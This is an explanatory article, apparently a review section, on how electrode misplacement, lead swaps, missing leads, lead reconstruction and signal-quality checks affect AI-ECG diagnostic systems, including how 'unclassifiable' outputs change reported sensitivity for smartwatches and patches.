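Swaps that involve the right leg have a different effect. If the right-arm and right-leg cables are swapped, lead II measures the difference between the two legs, which have almost the same voltage, so it prints as a nearly flat line. The chest leads change too, because the average voltage that the machine subtracts from them now includes a leg's voltage instead of the right arm's. This makes each chest lead too low by about a third of the true lead II, or about a third of a millivolt where lead II has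 a QRS complex 1 millivolt high.

Swapping the arm electrodes can make an ECG look like a heart attack. The swap turns lead I upside down, so its QRS complex starts with a downward wave (a Q wave), and Q waves in leads I and aVL are a sign of damage to the side wall of the heart. *Myocardial Infarction Simulated From Improper Telemetry (MISFIT)* describes a patient in whom this happened. On a single-lead recording, swapped arms invert the trace, and there are no chest leads to compare it with. *Arrhythmia Classification from the Abductive Interpretation of Short Single-Lead ECG Records* (2017) reports a number of inverted traces in a training set of 8,528 recordings. These were more likely to be classified as abnormal because their QRS complexes and T waves had unusual shapes and their P waves were harder to find.

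Swapping electrodes among the two arms and the left leg only rearranges or inverts leads, so developers can test for this error with a few lines of code that turn any stored ECG into exactly what the machine would have recorded with the cables crossed. Software that detects such a swap can also undo it exactly.

### Chest electrodes in the wrong place

A misplaced chest electrode can't be corrected this way, because the machine never recorded the voltage at the correct position. V1 and V2 belong in the fourth space between the ribs, on either side of the breastbone, and the usual mistake is to place them one or two spaces too high.

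A lead records an upward wave when the electrical impulse travels towards its electrode. If V1 and V2 are placed too high on the chest, more of the impulse travels away from them, so the small upward wave that normally starts their QRS complex shrinks or disappears. Its absence is also a sign of an old heart attack. *Accuracy of ECG chest electrode placements by paramedics* (Gregory, Kilner and colleagues, 2021) lists other false patterns from high electrodes, including a raised ST segment, upside-down T waves and an apparent delay in conduction on the right side of the heart. When V1 and V2 are in the second space between the ribs, the ST segment can also look like that of Brugada syndrome, an inherited condition that can cause sudden death. *Reliable Deep Learning–Based Detection of Misplaced Chest Electrodes During Electrocardiogram Recording* (Rjoob, Bond and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier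 work in which high electrodes concealed heart attacks and thickened heart muscle.

Small shifts probably matter less than this list suggests. *Quantifying variabilities in cardiac digital twin models of the electrocardiogram* (2024) moved electrodes on computer models of patients. This mainly changed the height of the R wave, the upward peak of the QRS complex, and upside-down T waves appeared only after an extreme displacement of V2. Even perfect placement would not remove all the variation, because the heart's position behind the ribs differs slightly from person to person, according to *The effect of precordial lead displacement on ECG morphology*.

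### How often it happens

Gregory and colleagues asked 52 British paramedics at a trade show to place the six chest electrodes on a male model in his twenties. Only three placed all six within 19 millimetres of the correct position. Most of the misplaced V1 and V2 electrodes were too high, a few by two rib spaces, and paramedics who misplaced V1 usually misplaced V2 by about the same amount (the correlation in height was 0.96). Placement is probably less accurate on real patients, because the model was healthy, of medium build and already undressed, and people who volunteer for such a test may be more careful than average. Experience in reading ECGs doesn't seem to help. In an earlier study they cite, 90% of cardiac technicians identified the correct position of V1, compared with 49% of nurses and 16% of cardiologists.

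Swapped cables are much rarer. Ramadurai, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, screened 1,000 ECGs at a hospital in Chennai for suspicious patterns and repeated the suspicious ones under supervision. They confirmed 15 swaps (1.5%): eight between the left arm and left leg, three between the two arms, and four among the chest electrodes. The ECG machine's own software detected none of them.

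The same study found no ECGs with V1 and V2 too high, which is hard to believe given the results from the paramedics. The screening looked for inverted or flat limb leads and for chest leads in which the R wave did not grow normally, and an electrode one rib space too high often causes neither. The 1.5% is therefore a fair estimate of visible swaps but almost no use for estimating how often electrodes are shifted. Doctors who clean a test set by eye will often miss shifted electrodes for the same reason.

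### Moving the electrodes on the same person

The best way to measure how misplacement affects an AI-ECG system is to record the same person twice, with the electrodes in different places. Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026) did this with a commercial Japanese ECG machine in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk*. The machine's built-in network uses an ECG with a normal rhythm to estimate how likely it is that the patient has already had episodes of atrial fibrillation, on a four-level scale from low to high. The researchers stuck 26 electrodes on each of 30 people and recorded twelve ECGs per person in about 15 minutes, moving the cables from one set of electrodes to another.

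The result changed by two or more levels in 5 of the 30 people when the chest electrodes were one rib space too high, and in 7 when they were one space too low. Hamada and colleagues conclude that accurate placement is critical. But when they repeated the standard recording without moving the electrodes, the result also changed that much in 4 people.

That leaves a difference of one to three people. For the low electrodes, six people had a large change only when the electrodes moved, and three had one only on the plain repeat. If moving the electrodes made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. Chance also seems to explain why moving only the left-leg electrode to the torso produced five large changes, while moving all four limb electrodes there produced one. Misplacement may well affect this network, but a study of 30 people is too small to show it.

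There is much stronger evidence that the network's results vary between repeat ECGs even without misplacement. When Hamada and colleagues ran the same 60 stored recordings through the network again, every result was the same, so the variation must come from the recordings and not the software. In a separate group of 149 patients who had two ECGs within four minutes, the risk level changed in 51%, though nearly always by a single step. Any study of misplacement therefore needs a repeat ECG without misplacement as its baseline. Without one, Hamada and colleagues would have had every reason to attribute large changes in up to a quarter of people to the electrodes.

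These numbers may not apply to other tasks. A network that detects a blocked artery relies heavily on the height of the ST segment in the chest leads, so it could be more sensitive to electrode position than one that detects a tendency to atrial fibrillation. Ramadurai and colleagues write that popular ECG software often wrongly reports a weak heart or a STEMI when leads are misplaced, but they give no figures.

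### Simulated misplacement

Simulation can cover far more cases, provided that it changes what a real mistake would change. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LVCG*, built a network around the vectorcardiogram, which represents the heart's electrical activity as a single arrow that changes length and direction in three dimensions. Each lead measures the arrow from one direction:

$$e_l(t) = \mathbf{u}_l^{\mathsf{T}}\,\mathbf{v}(t)$$

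Here $\mathbf{v}(t)$ is the arrow at time $t$, $\mathbf{u}_l$ is the fixed direction of lead $l$, and $e_l(t)$ is the voltage in that lead. The system finds the arrow that best fits the lead voltages, and a network then learns from that arrow. In principle, this should separate the heart's activity from the positions of the electrodes.

Huang and colleagues tested this idea by adding random errors to the table of lead directions or rotating all the directions together. The average AUROC over six classification tasks was 0.676 with the correct table, 0.674 after a 30-degree rotation, and 0.517, barely better than chance, after a 150-degree rotation.

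This test rotated every lead direction by the same angle without changing the recordings. That only rotates the arrow that the system recovers, which resembles a heart sitting at a different angle in the chest. If a nurse places V1 and V2 too high, however, only those two of the twelve leads change, so the leads no longer fit together as the model assumes. Huang and colleagues also used only 1% of the training labels for this test, so the networks were fairly weak and had less accuracy to lose. The researchers acknowledge that they had no group of patients with documented misplacement, and that the results for small rotations should not be taken as proof of immunity to placement errors.

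### Automatic detection

Programs that detect swapped limb cables mostly look for patterns that a heart, healthy or sick, rarely produces. *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG* reviews these methods. A lead II that is flat, or smaller than 0.185 millivolts from peak to trough, suggests that the right arm and right leg cables are swapped. For other swaps, programs use the size of the P wave and the overall direction of the P wave and QRS complex. Some programs use the overlap between leads. The eight independent leads (two limb leads and the six chest leads) all record the same heart, so a program can estimate each one from the others and warn if the estimate is far off. Unlike checking that III = II − I, this method can catch a swap, because the chest leads supply evidence that the limb cables do not affect.

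These methods have trouble with patients whose hearts really are unusual. Fayn and Rubel (2020), in *False Alarm Reduction in Self-Care by Personalized Automatic Detection*, compare each new ECG with an older one from the same person. They simulate six possible cable swaps on the new recording, and if a simulated version matches the older ECG better than the recording itself does, the cables are probably crossed. This seems sensible for people who record themselves at home, but it requires a correctly recorded older ECG, and a new heart attack can also make the two recordings differ.

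Shifted chest electrodes are harder to detect. Rjoob and colleagues used recordings from 453 people who each wore 117 electrodes at once, so they could extract V1 and V2 from both the right and the wrong positions during the same heartbeat. Their best network told the two apart with 93.0% accuracy when the electrodes were two rib spaces too high, but only 74.7% when they were one space too high. Eleven physicians, who saw only V1 and V2, were 60% accurate on the two-space error, where guessing would give 50%.

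Half of the test ECGs had misplaced electrodes, so the network's accuracy is a poor guide to how many of its warnings would be correct in a hospital. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 93%, and one ECG in twenty had V1 and V2 placed two intercostal spaces too high, about 41% of its warnings would be correct (its positive predictive value, or PPV). A low PPV is easier to accept here than in a test for heart disease, though, because checking the electrodes after a false warning takes only a minute or two.

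### Missing leads

If an electrode falls off, the ECG machine may leave a lead blank. In *HeartBeatAI*, Gupta, Panwar and Roy (2026) tested their rhythm classifier by blanking one to three randomly chosen leads in each recording. With three leads missing, its macro-F1 (the average F1 across diagnoses, each counted equally) fell by 14%, compared with more than 35% for a standard network. They do not state which dataset these results come from, or whether the falls are relative or in percentage points. If the classifier's score started at 0.50, a relative fall of 14% would leave 0.43, while a fall of 14 points would leave 0.36.

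Gupta and colleagues credit a component that gives more weight to the leads that still work. They may be right, but the standard network also lacked their other changes to the design and training, so the comparison can't show which changes helped.

Randomly blanking leads is also an unrealistic way to simulate a lost electrode. A loose left-arm electrode disturbs every lead except II, including the chest leads. With only three leads blanked, at least three limb leads always remain, and any two are enough for a program to calculate the other four exactly, without AI. Only the blanked chest leads therefore remove information. Some of the standard network's drop in performance probably came from never having seen a blank lead in training.

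### Twelve leads from fewer electrodes

A missing chest lead can only be estimated, and some portable devices estimate most of the ECG. AliveCor's Kardia 12L and HeartBeam's card-sized recorder aim to provide a twelve-lead ECG from fewer than ten electrodes.

The estimate can be good because neighbouring leads record similar signals. With the lead directions that Huang and colleagues use, V3 is almost exactly 0.58 × (V2 + V4). *Deep learning model for ECG reconstruction reveals the information content* (2025) reports a consistent result from its search for the two limb leads and two chest leads that best reconstruct the rest. V3 was the most useful chest lead on its own, but the best set was I, II, V2 and V4. The limb leads are a poor substitute for chest leads because they all lie in one plane and record nothing of the front-to-back direction.

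The same formula can miss a small heart attack. If the attack raises the ST segment in V3 but leaves it level in V2 and V4, the formula gives a level ST segment in V3 too. A trained network can do better than a fixed formula when the damage leaves some trace in the leads it receives. If there is no trace, the network will fill in what was typical of similar patients in its training data, and the result will look like an ordinary ECG. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single arrow only approximates the real electrical field, which is far more complex.

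The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appears to have seen a similar problem with HeartBeam's software. It refused to clear the software in November 2025, finding it not equivalent to a device already on the market. HeartBeam appealed and won clearance in December. In a trial of nearly 200 patients, the software's reconstructed ECGs matched simultaneous twelve-lead recordings 93.4% of the time, according to Fierce Biotech's *HeartBeam swells on turning FDA rejection into ECG clearance*.

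HeartBeam's published indications describe the reconstructed leads as "similar, but not identical" to standard ones. The clearance allows clinicians to use them only to identify a normal rhythm and six common disturbances, such as atrial fibrillation and extra beats, and not to identify a heart attack, thickened heart muscle or a conduction disorder. The software also does no analysis itself, so the clearance does not support passing its output to an AI-ECG system trained on real twelve-lead recordings.

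Reconstructed leads can have a large error in the ST segment and still show the rhythm, because judging rhythm mostly requires the timing of the beats and a visible P wave. A high correlation between real and reconstructed leads is also weak evidence that the ST segment is accurate, because the tall QRS complex dominates the correlation. The ST error in millivolts is more informative. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt nine leads from three, the average ST error was 0.20 millivolts, twice the elevation that defines a STEMI in most leads. When they started from five leads, it was 0.21. Their system did slightly better than an earlier one (0.23), but neither is nearly accurate enough to diagnose a heart attack from the ST segment.

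HeartBeam plans to seek clearance for detecting heart attacks. To support that use, a company would need to record patients with chest pain simultaneously on its own device and a standard machine, report the ST error for each lead, and compare the diagnoses from both ECGs with angiography. Some patients should have a blocked artery that shows in only one or two chest leads, since reconstruction is most likely to lose those signs. Most studies delete leads from archived hospital ECGs, which is not enough because a technician placed those electrodes on a patient lying still. At home, patients will position the device themselves, and an error in one recorded lead can spread to every lead the software builds from it.

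## How does a system decide that a recording is too poor to read?

Many AI-ECG systems check the quality of a recording before they interpret it. If the quality is too low, the system labels the recording unclassifiable instead of giving a diagnosis, and someone can record the ECG again. This prevents some wrong readings but makes published accuracy harder to interpret, because studies often calculate accuracy only on the recordings that passed.

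### Simple rules and signal quality indices

A system can detect the easiest faults without AI. A lead that stays at exactly the same voltage for several seconds is flat, probably because an electrode has come off. A lead stuck at the highest or lowest voltage the machine can record is saturated, which means the true signal is out of range. *Data Driven Approach to ECG Signal Quality Assessment using Multistep SVM classification* (Kužílek, Huptych and colleagues) uses simple rules to discard recordings with detached electrodes or very large noise, and a trained classifier for the harder cases.

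For those harder cases, software usually calculates one or more signal quality indices, which are numbers that estimate how usable a recording is.

One index measures the agreement between two programs that detect QRS complexes differently. In *Flexible Composites Based on PEDOT:PSS for Environmentally Friendly Electrocardiography Electrodes*, one program filters the trace to emphasise the energy of the QRS complex, and the other measures the length of the curve. Both find the same beats on a clean trace, but noise tends to cause errors at different moments in each. The index is the number of beats that both programs find, divided by the number that at least one finds. If one finds 12 beats, the other finds 10, and 9 of these match, the index is 9/13, or 0.69. The index can stay high when noise hides only the P waves, because both programs will still find every QRS complex.

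Another index is kurtosis, which measures how much of a signal's variation comes from rare, extreme values:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ voltage samples, $\bar{x}$ is their mean and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 3. An ECG has a higher kurtosis because it stays near the baseline most of the time and then spikes. *Robustness of electrocardiogram signal quality indices* (Rahman, Karmakar and colleagues, 2022) gives a kurtosis above 5 as the usual sign of a clean recording.

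That threshold is quite lenient. An artificial trace with one triangular spike a second, 1 millivolt high and 0.08 seconds wide, has a kurtosis of about 21. Adding Gaussian noise with the same power as the signal lowers the kurtosis to about 7, so the trace still passes, even though that much noise would hide the P and T waves of a real ECG. A sudden jerk of an electrode can raise the kurtosis, because it also produces rare, extreme values.

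A third common index is the share of the signal's power that lies between 5 and 15 Hz, where most of the QRS complex's energy is. *Characterisation of Textile Embedded Electrodes for Use in a Neonatal Smart Mattress* gives a share of 0.5 to 0.8 for an acceptable ECG. Muscle noise lowers the share and electrode motion raises it. Rahman and colleagues use the same limits but calculate the share differently. The mattress study divides by the power between 5 and 40 Hz, so slow baseline wander has no effect on the index, while Rahman and colleagues divide by all the power from 0 to 45 Hz, so baseline wander lowers it.

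Rahman and colleagues tested four indices with fixed thresholds on six public datasets. Kurtosis classified up to 90% of segments correctly in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database but no more than 57% in recordings from a telehealth device with dry metal electrodes, so a threshold that works on one device may not work on another. Kurtosis was also the best of the four at detecting noise, but on average it caught only 40% of the noisy one-second segments. A segment counted as noisy if noise hid any of the waves, so some of the noisy segments that passed were probably good enough for counting beats.

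Combining several indices helps, because they respond to different faults. *Wearable and Invisible ECG Quality and Usability Assessment in Cockpit Monitoring* uses four for this reason. (One of them is called bSQI, the usual name for agreement between two beat detectors, but in this study it measures how closely each beat resembles the average beat.)

### What counts as a bad recording

To test a quality check, researchers need recordings that people have graded. The best-known set comes from a 2011 PhysioNet competition to write software that could show a health worker, within seconds, whether to repeat an ECG. *Improving the Quality of ECGs Collected Using Mobile Phones* (Silva, Moody and Celi) describes how 23 volunteers graded 2,000 twelve-lead ECGs from A to F. The organisers converted the grades to numbers (A = 0.95, B = 0.85, C = 0.75, D = 0.6, F = 0) and accepted an ECG if its average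 was at least 0.7 and no more than one person had given it an F. Two As and an F average 0.63, so if three people graded an ECG, one F could get it rejected even if the other two gave it an A.

The best entry agreed with these verdicts on 93.2% of ECGs. This figure is slightly inflated because teams had up to five attempts at the same test set. The scoring also excluded 267 of the 2,000 ECGs because their grade was indeterminate, but this probably did not make the test much easier, since nearly all of them had received only one grade. A bigger limitation is that ten of the 23 graders had never read an ECG before. Their grades were consistent with one another, but they may have been judging whether a trace looked tidy rather than whether a cardiologist could use it.

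*Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB)* (Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues, 2020) defines quality by how much of the signal a reader can still use. In class 1, all the waves are clear enough to measure. In class 2, only the QRS complexes are reliable. In class 3, the QRS complexes are unreliable too, and the recording is useless. Three experts used these classes to grade single-lead recordings of at least 24 hours, made during people's daily lives. The noise is therefore real, but it comes from only 15 people, and the experts graded only three of the 18 recordings in full.

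### Learned quality models

Developers can train a model to predict the experts' grades instead of setting a threshold for each index by hand. Lueken, Gramlich and colleagues (2023) did this in *Automated Signal Quality Assessment of Single-Lead ECG Recordings*, using recordings from a screening study for atrial fibrillation. Staff at 90 pharmacies in Aachen, Germany, asked 7,295 people aged 65 and over to hold a metal stick in both hands for a minute while it recorded a single lead. Experts rated the usable recordings from 0 (excellent) to 3 (uninterpretable).

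The model first removes stretches with motion artefact. It then calculates 22 features, including kurtosis, heart rate, the power of the QRS complex and the similarity of the average beat to a typical clean one from the same device, and combines them into a score. The score's correlation with the expert ratings was 0.75 in validation and 0.60 on the fifth of the recordings held out for testing, so in the test it accounted for about 36% of the variation in the ratings. That makes it useful but far from a replacement for the experts, although their ratings may not have been entirely consistent. The model was much better at separating uninterpretable recordings from all the others, where its sensitivity and specificity averaged 95%. But only 77 recordings in the whole dataset were uninterpretable, so the test set would have contained about 15 of them.

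In *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection*, Han, Heo and colleagues (2025) train a network only on clean ECGs, without using noise grades as training targets. They convert each lead into an image showing its power at each frequency over time, and the network learns to remove random noise added to these images. To grade a new recording, the system adds some noise to its image, uses the network to remove it and compares the result with the original image. The network can reproduce a clean ECG closely, but it turns artefacts into something more like a clean ECG, which leaves a large difference. A smaller difference gives a higher quality score.

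Han and colleagues measured how far apart the quality scores of clean and noisy recordings were in five comparisons across three datasets, including BUT QDB and the 2011 competition set. Their method separated the two groups the most or second most in each comparison. They also trained a separate classifier to tell atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm in 9,905 recordings, and found that its accuracy fell as the quality score fell.

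This supports using the score to decide which results to trust, but noise may not explain the whole drop. In another dataset, clean ECGs with abnormalities had lower scores than clean normal ones, so some low-scoring recordings may have been hard to classify because the heart was abnormal. The method also ignores frequencies below 0.5 Hz and barely detects baseline wander, so it would be a poor safeguard for a system that uses the ST segment to detect heart attacks. It can also miss brief noise because the score is averaged over ten seconds.

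A quality check can mistake heart disease for noise. In *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment*, Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026) trained a network to separate clean recordings from noisy ones, then ran it on a hospital dataset that they assumed was clean. It passed 91% of the normal recordings but only 66% of those with atrial fibrillation. In a second dataset, it passed 58% of recordings from people with pacemakers. This was a student project, and a commercial system may do better. But even a perfect detector, if it ran after a quality check like this one, could find at most 66 of every 100 people with atrial fibrillation.

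### From a score to a decision

A developer then has to choose a rule that turns the quality score into an action. The simplest rule uses two thresholds. The system reads the recording normally if the score is above the higher one, reads it with a warning if the score is between the two, and returns "unclassifiable" if the score is below the lower one. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for multi-day recordings. The system either excludes poor segments from the automatic analysis or flags them to the clinician.

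The thresholds should depend on the task. A class 2 recording in BUT QDB is good enough to measure heart rate and show an irregular rhythm, but not to measure the ST segment. From such a recording, a system that analyzes both rhythm and the ST segment could report the rhythm and withhold any conclusion about a heart attack.

Lueken and colleagues' data had no obvious quality threshold for rejecting recordings. They compared the stick's automatic results with the experts' diagnoses and found that 3.2% might be wrong. These possible errors were spread almost evenly over recordings of good and poor quality, so a stricter threshold would remove more of them only gradually, and more people would have to repeat the test.

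### How refusals change reported accuracy

Suppose 100 people with atrial fibrillation each record an ECG, and the system returns "unclassifiable" for 20 of them. If its sensitivity on the other 80 is 95%, it finds 76 people. A study can report this as a sensitivity of 95% or 76%, depending on whether it counts the refusals:

$$\text{share found} = (1 - \text{share refused}) \times \text{sensitivity on the rest}$$

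The share refused here is the share among people with the disease, which may be much higher than the share among everyone tested.

Two studies by watchmakers show how large the difference can be. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch* (Campo, Elie and colleagues, 2022) tested the Withings ScanWatch. *Clinical evaluation of a spot-check ECG for the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation* (Lambert, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested the Masimo W1.

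| | Campo and colleagues | Lambert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People with atrial fibrillation | 100 | 165 |
| Correctly flagged | 77 | 148 |
| Called normal | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 20 | 16 |
| Sensitivity without refusals | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| Share of all cases found | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Normal rhythms not classified | 4 of 113 | 1 of 169 |

Even the 89.7% was calculated after Lambert and colleagues excluded recordings that the watch labelled as noise and people whose heart rate was outside the watch's range. They counted 178 people in atrial fibrillation during the test, 13 more than the table includes. If the watch flagged none of those 13, it detected 83% of the 178.

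Exclusions can also hide false alarms. Campo and colleagues report a specificity of 100%, but this figure excludes 45 people with other rhythm disturbances. The watch wrongly classified 11 of them as having atrial fibrillation.

Sensitivity calculated without refusals is useful to a patient whose watch has just reported a normal rhythm, because it shows how often the watch gives that result to someone with atrial fibrillation. Including refusals shows how many cases a screening programme would find if nobody repeated the test. Repeating the test can find many of the cases missed because of refusals. In the example with 20 refusals, if half of those people got a readable recording on the second attempt, the system would find nine or ten more cases.

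Reporting only the first figure also rewards developers for refusing difficult recordings. A system that reads everyone's recording with 85% sensitivity finds 85 of 100 cases, more than the system that finds 76, but its first figure looks worse. Studies should therefore report both figures and the share refused, separately for people with and without the disease. *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction* (Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), a review of 108 AI-ECG studies, lists incomplete reporting of robustness among the most common weaknesses.

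### How often watches refuse, and whom

Lambert and colleagues note that other makers of similar watches have reported inconclusive rates of 12% to 20%. In *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, a review of 18 studies, Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) found that only 3% of watch ECGs were hard to read by eye. This suggests that a doctor could read many of the recordings that the algorithms refuse. But in Campo and colleagues' study, cardiologists judged 23 of the 262 watch traces unreadable, while the algorithm labelled only 18 as noise.

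Independent tests can find higher rates of inconclusive results. Lambert and colleagues cite a comparison of several devices in which the rate reached 26%, compared with 5% in their own study. Rates at home may be higher still, because studies often test devices under ideal conditions. In the Swiss comparison *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, for example, patients sat at rest at a table.

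*Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* reports on everyday use of the Apple Watch after a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. The watch did not classify 31% of the first 1,093 ECGs that patients sent in. This overstates the rate for all recordings, because patients were more likely to send one in if the watch had not classified it as normal.

A system may leave a recording unclassified for reasons other than noise. *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation*, which compared three watches, lists "poor recording", "inconclusive recording", "low heart rate" and "high heart rate" among the possible results. In the Apple Watch study, experts found atrial fibrillation in 57% of the ECGs that the watch did not classify because of a high heart rate. A recording with that result should be reviewed by a doctor, not repeated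 until the watch gives an answer.

Watches also reject recordings more often from older people and from people with atrial fibrillation. In Lambert and colleagues' study, the people whose recordings were rejected had an average age of 73, compared with 56 for everyone else. Campo and colleagues found that the odds of an inconclusive result were about four times as high both in people over 65 and in people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Screening mainly targets older people, so a trial in younger volunteers will probably underestimate how often recordings are rejected in a real programme.

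### How strict should the check be?

The main argument for a strict check is that noise can produce convincing false diagnoses. *Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections* explains that a short burst of noise can add false QRS complexes to a regular rhythm, making it look irregular and leading the software to report atrial fibrillation. Screening programmes may collect hundreds of thousands of recordings, so even a low rate of such errors gives the reviewing doctors a lot of work.

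A strict check also does little harm when the recording is easy to repeat. Silva and colleagues were considering rural clinics that send ECGs to distant experts. If the expert finds a day later that the trace is unreadable, the patient may already have gone home to a village far away. With an immediate warning, the clinic can repeat the recording in perhaps a minute.

But a strict quality check can exclude the people who most need the test. In the Aachen study, experts found atrial fibrillation in 1.8% of excellent recordings, 4.2% of good ones and 11.8% of poor ones. A system that rejected recordings rated poor or worse would exclude 20% of all participants but 42% of those with known atrial fibrillation (158 of 374). Some of this link may come from the grading, since the experts rated quality by how well they could identify the rhythm, and atrial fibrillation has no P waves to help them.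 Even so, the excluded patients would not get a reading.

Repeating the test also doesn't help if the cause is permanent. A patient with a tremor will produce muscle noise every time. In a patient with obesity, the extra tissue between the heart and the electrodes can weaken the signal, so the same amount of noise obscures it more. Someone who is shivering, breathless or in severe pain may be unable to keep still, and if they have a blocked artery, several failed attempts could delay treatment.

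A reasonable compromise is to set a strict quality standard for automatic conclusions but always show the trace. After one or two failed attempts, or immediately in an emergency, the system should pass the ECG to a clinician with a note about which leads are unreliable. It also makes sense to require better quality for a normal result than for an urgent warning, because a false "normal" may end the investigation, while a doctor will usually check a warning.

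### Can the model's own confidence replace a quality check?

A system could reject recordings for which the diagnostic network's score falls near the threshold, since such a score suggests low confidence. This would be simpler than adding a separate quality check, because the network already produces the score. Noise sometimes lowers confidence, as Li and colleagues found with DeepArrhythmia.

Noise can also push scores in one direction. In Khunte and colleagues' test, portable-device noise raised almost everyone's score. Rejecting only the recordings that scored near the threshold would not reliably have prevented the resulting false alarms.

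Low confidence can also come from either a noisy trace or a clean recording of a borderline case. If the trace is noisy, someone should fix the electrodes. If the case is borderline, another ECG will probably give the same answer, and the patient may need a different test. A separate quality score helps to tell the two causes apart. Kontou and colleagues use one network to screen for noise and another to classify the rhythm and show the clinician its confidence.

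Neither is a good safeguard against misplaced electrodes, which can produce a clean trace. In the 2011 competition, participants identified 149 ECGs with likely misplacement, but they agreed on at most 23% of them. An expert had graded three of the suspected ECGs and called none of them unacceptable.

Developers can test whether a diagnostic network's confidence is enough to identify unreadable recordings by giving it recordings that contain no heartbeat. Mao and colleagues ran their quality model on the three MIT-BIH recordings of pure noise, and it accepted only 2.2% of the segments. If a diagnostic network returns confident diagnoses for the same recordings, it needs a separate quality check.

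## Do hospital-trained models work on patches, watches and photographs?

Researchers train most AI-ECG systems on twelve-lead hospital recordings because they can get millions of them with diagnoses attached. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer* (Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) reports that device makers keep most patch and watch recordings private, and that the labels in public collections cover little besides rhythm. A developer who wants to detect heart disease with a watch therefore usually starts from hospital ECGs. The resulting model can work well on the watch if the developer prepared it for a single lead, but otherwise it may be useless there, however good it is on twelve leads.

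### What changes outside the hospital

A watch has two metal contacts, one against the wrist and one that the wearer touches with the other hand. They record lead I, as *Wearable Electrocardiogram Technology* explains. Without chest leads, a watch can miss a heart attack in the front wall of the heart. The contacts also lack the gel that keeps a hospital electrode's electrical connection steady when the skin moves, so a loose grip adds noise.

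A patch stays on the chest for days, with its electrodes close together, and its trace may match none of the twelve standard leads. It may also sample the signal less often than a hospital machine. VitalConnect's patch takes 125 samples a second, according to a digest of US regulatory filings by the consultancy Innolitics. A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, here 62.5 Hz, while Kligfield and colleagues recommend 150 Hz for measuring the QRS peak. The missing frequencies hardly matter for rhythm, but they could matter to a network that learned from fine detail in hospital ECGs. Portable devices also often filter out more of the signal, which can distort the ST segment.

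Long recordings also give a program far more chances to be wrong. At 70 beats a minute, two weeks contain about 1.4 million heartbeats. A program that mislabelled one beat in 10,000 would make a mistake in about one of every 860 ten-second hospital ECGs, but about 140 in every two-week recording.

### Two weeks of heartbeats

Technicians normally review these long recordings using rule-based software and pass selected stretches to a doctor. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model called DeepRhythmAI could replace the technicians. The study ran the model on stored recordings from 14,606 American patients who had worn a portable two-lead recorder (leads II and III) for an average of 14 days. During ordinary care, 167 technicians had already labelled the same recordings beat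 by beat.

Nobody could recheck 211,010 days of ECG by hand. The researchers instead had a program search randomly chosen recordings for stretches where the model, the technicians or both had reported a particular rhythm. Panels of three experts then labelled 5,235 strips, each 34 seconds long, without knowing what the model or the technicians had reported. The main comparison covered five critical rhythms:

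- atrial fibrillation for at least 30 seconds
- another fast rhythm from above the ventricles for at least 30 seconds
- ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm from the ventricles, for at least 10 seconds
- a pause of at least 3.5 seconds
- a complete block between the upper and lower chambers

| | DeepRhythmAI | Technicians |
|---|---|---|
| Missed critical rhythms per 1,000 patients | 3.2 | 44.3 |
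| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 12 | 5 |
| Sensitivity, all critical rhythms | 98.6% | 80.3% |
| PPV, all critical rhythms | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| Sensitivity, ventricular tachycardia | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| PPV, ventricular tachycardia | 27.2% | 67.7% |

For 1,000 patients monitored for 14 days, these rates mean about 41 fewer missed rhythms and 98 more false alarms, or roughly 2.4 extra false alarms for each extra rhythm found. That seems worthwhile if a doctor reviews every alarm, but least so for ventricular tachycardia, where nearly three in four of the model's alarms were false and each one may prompt an urgent call to the patient.

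The sensitivities are probably too high for both the model and the technicians. The experts saw only rhythms that the model or the technicians had reported, so rhythms that both missed were not counted. A rhythm also counted as missed only if every episode in the recording went unnoticed. The experts' strips carried the model's beat markers, which may have favoured the model slightly, although the technicians' software placed 98% of its beats in the same positions on the strips that technicians had missed. The technicians relied on one rule-based program, which may have caused some of their misses.

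DeepRhythmAI's developers trained it on 69,706 long-term recordings, and Medicalgorithmics makes both the model and the recorder, so it is also not a hospital model moved to a new device. The study is good evidence for building a model around the device it will be used with. Johnson and colleagues caution that their results do not extend to other algorithms, and that the model may perform differently on other signals. They also used only stored recordings, so no doctor had to act on the model's reports.

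In prospective use, people have often reviewed the models' findings. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a screening trial in which participants wore an adhesive patch. A neural network from the patch's maker, iRhythm, picked out possible arrhythmias. Technicians reviewed these before a report went to the researchers, so the trial tested the network and the technicians together.

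### From twelve leads to one

Coppola and colleagues tested how hospital models perform without adaptation. They used seven published foundation models and a model of their own, RELAY. Foundation models are networks that first learn general features from a very large collection of ECGs and are then trained for particular tasks. The team trained each model for its tasks on twelve-lead recordings, then tested it on fewer leads without further training.

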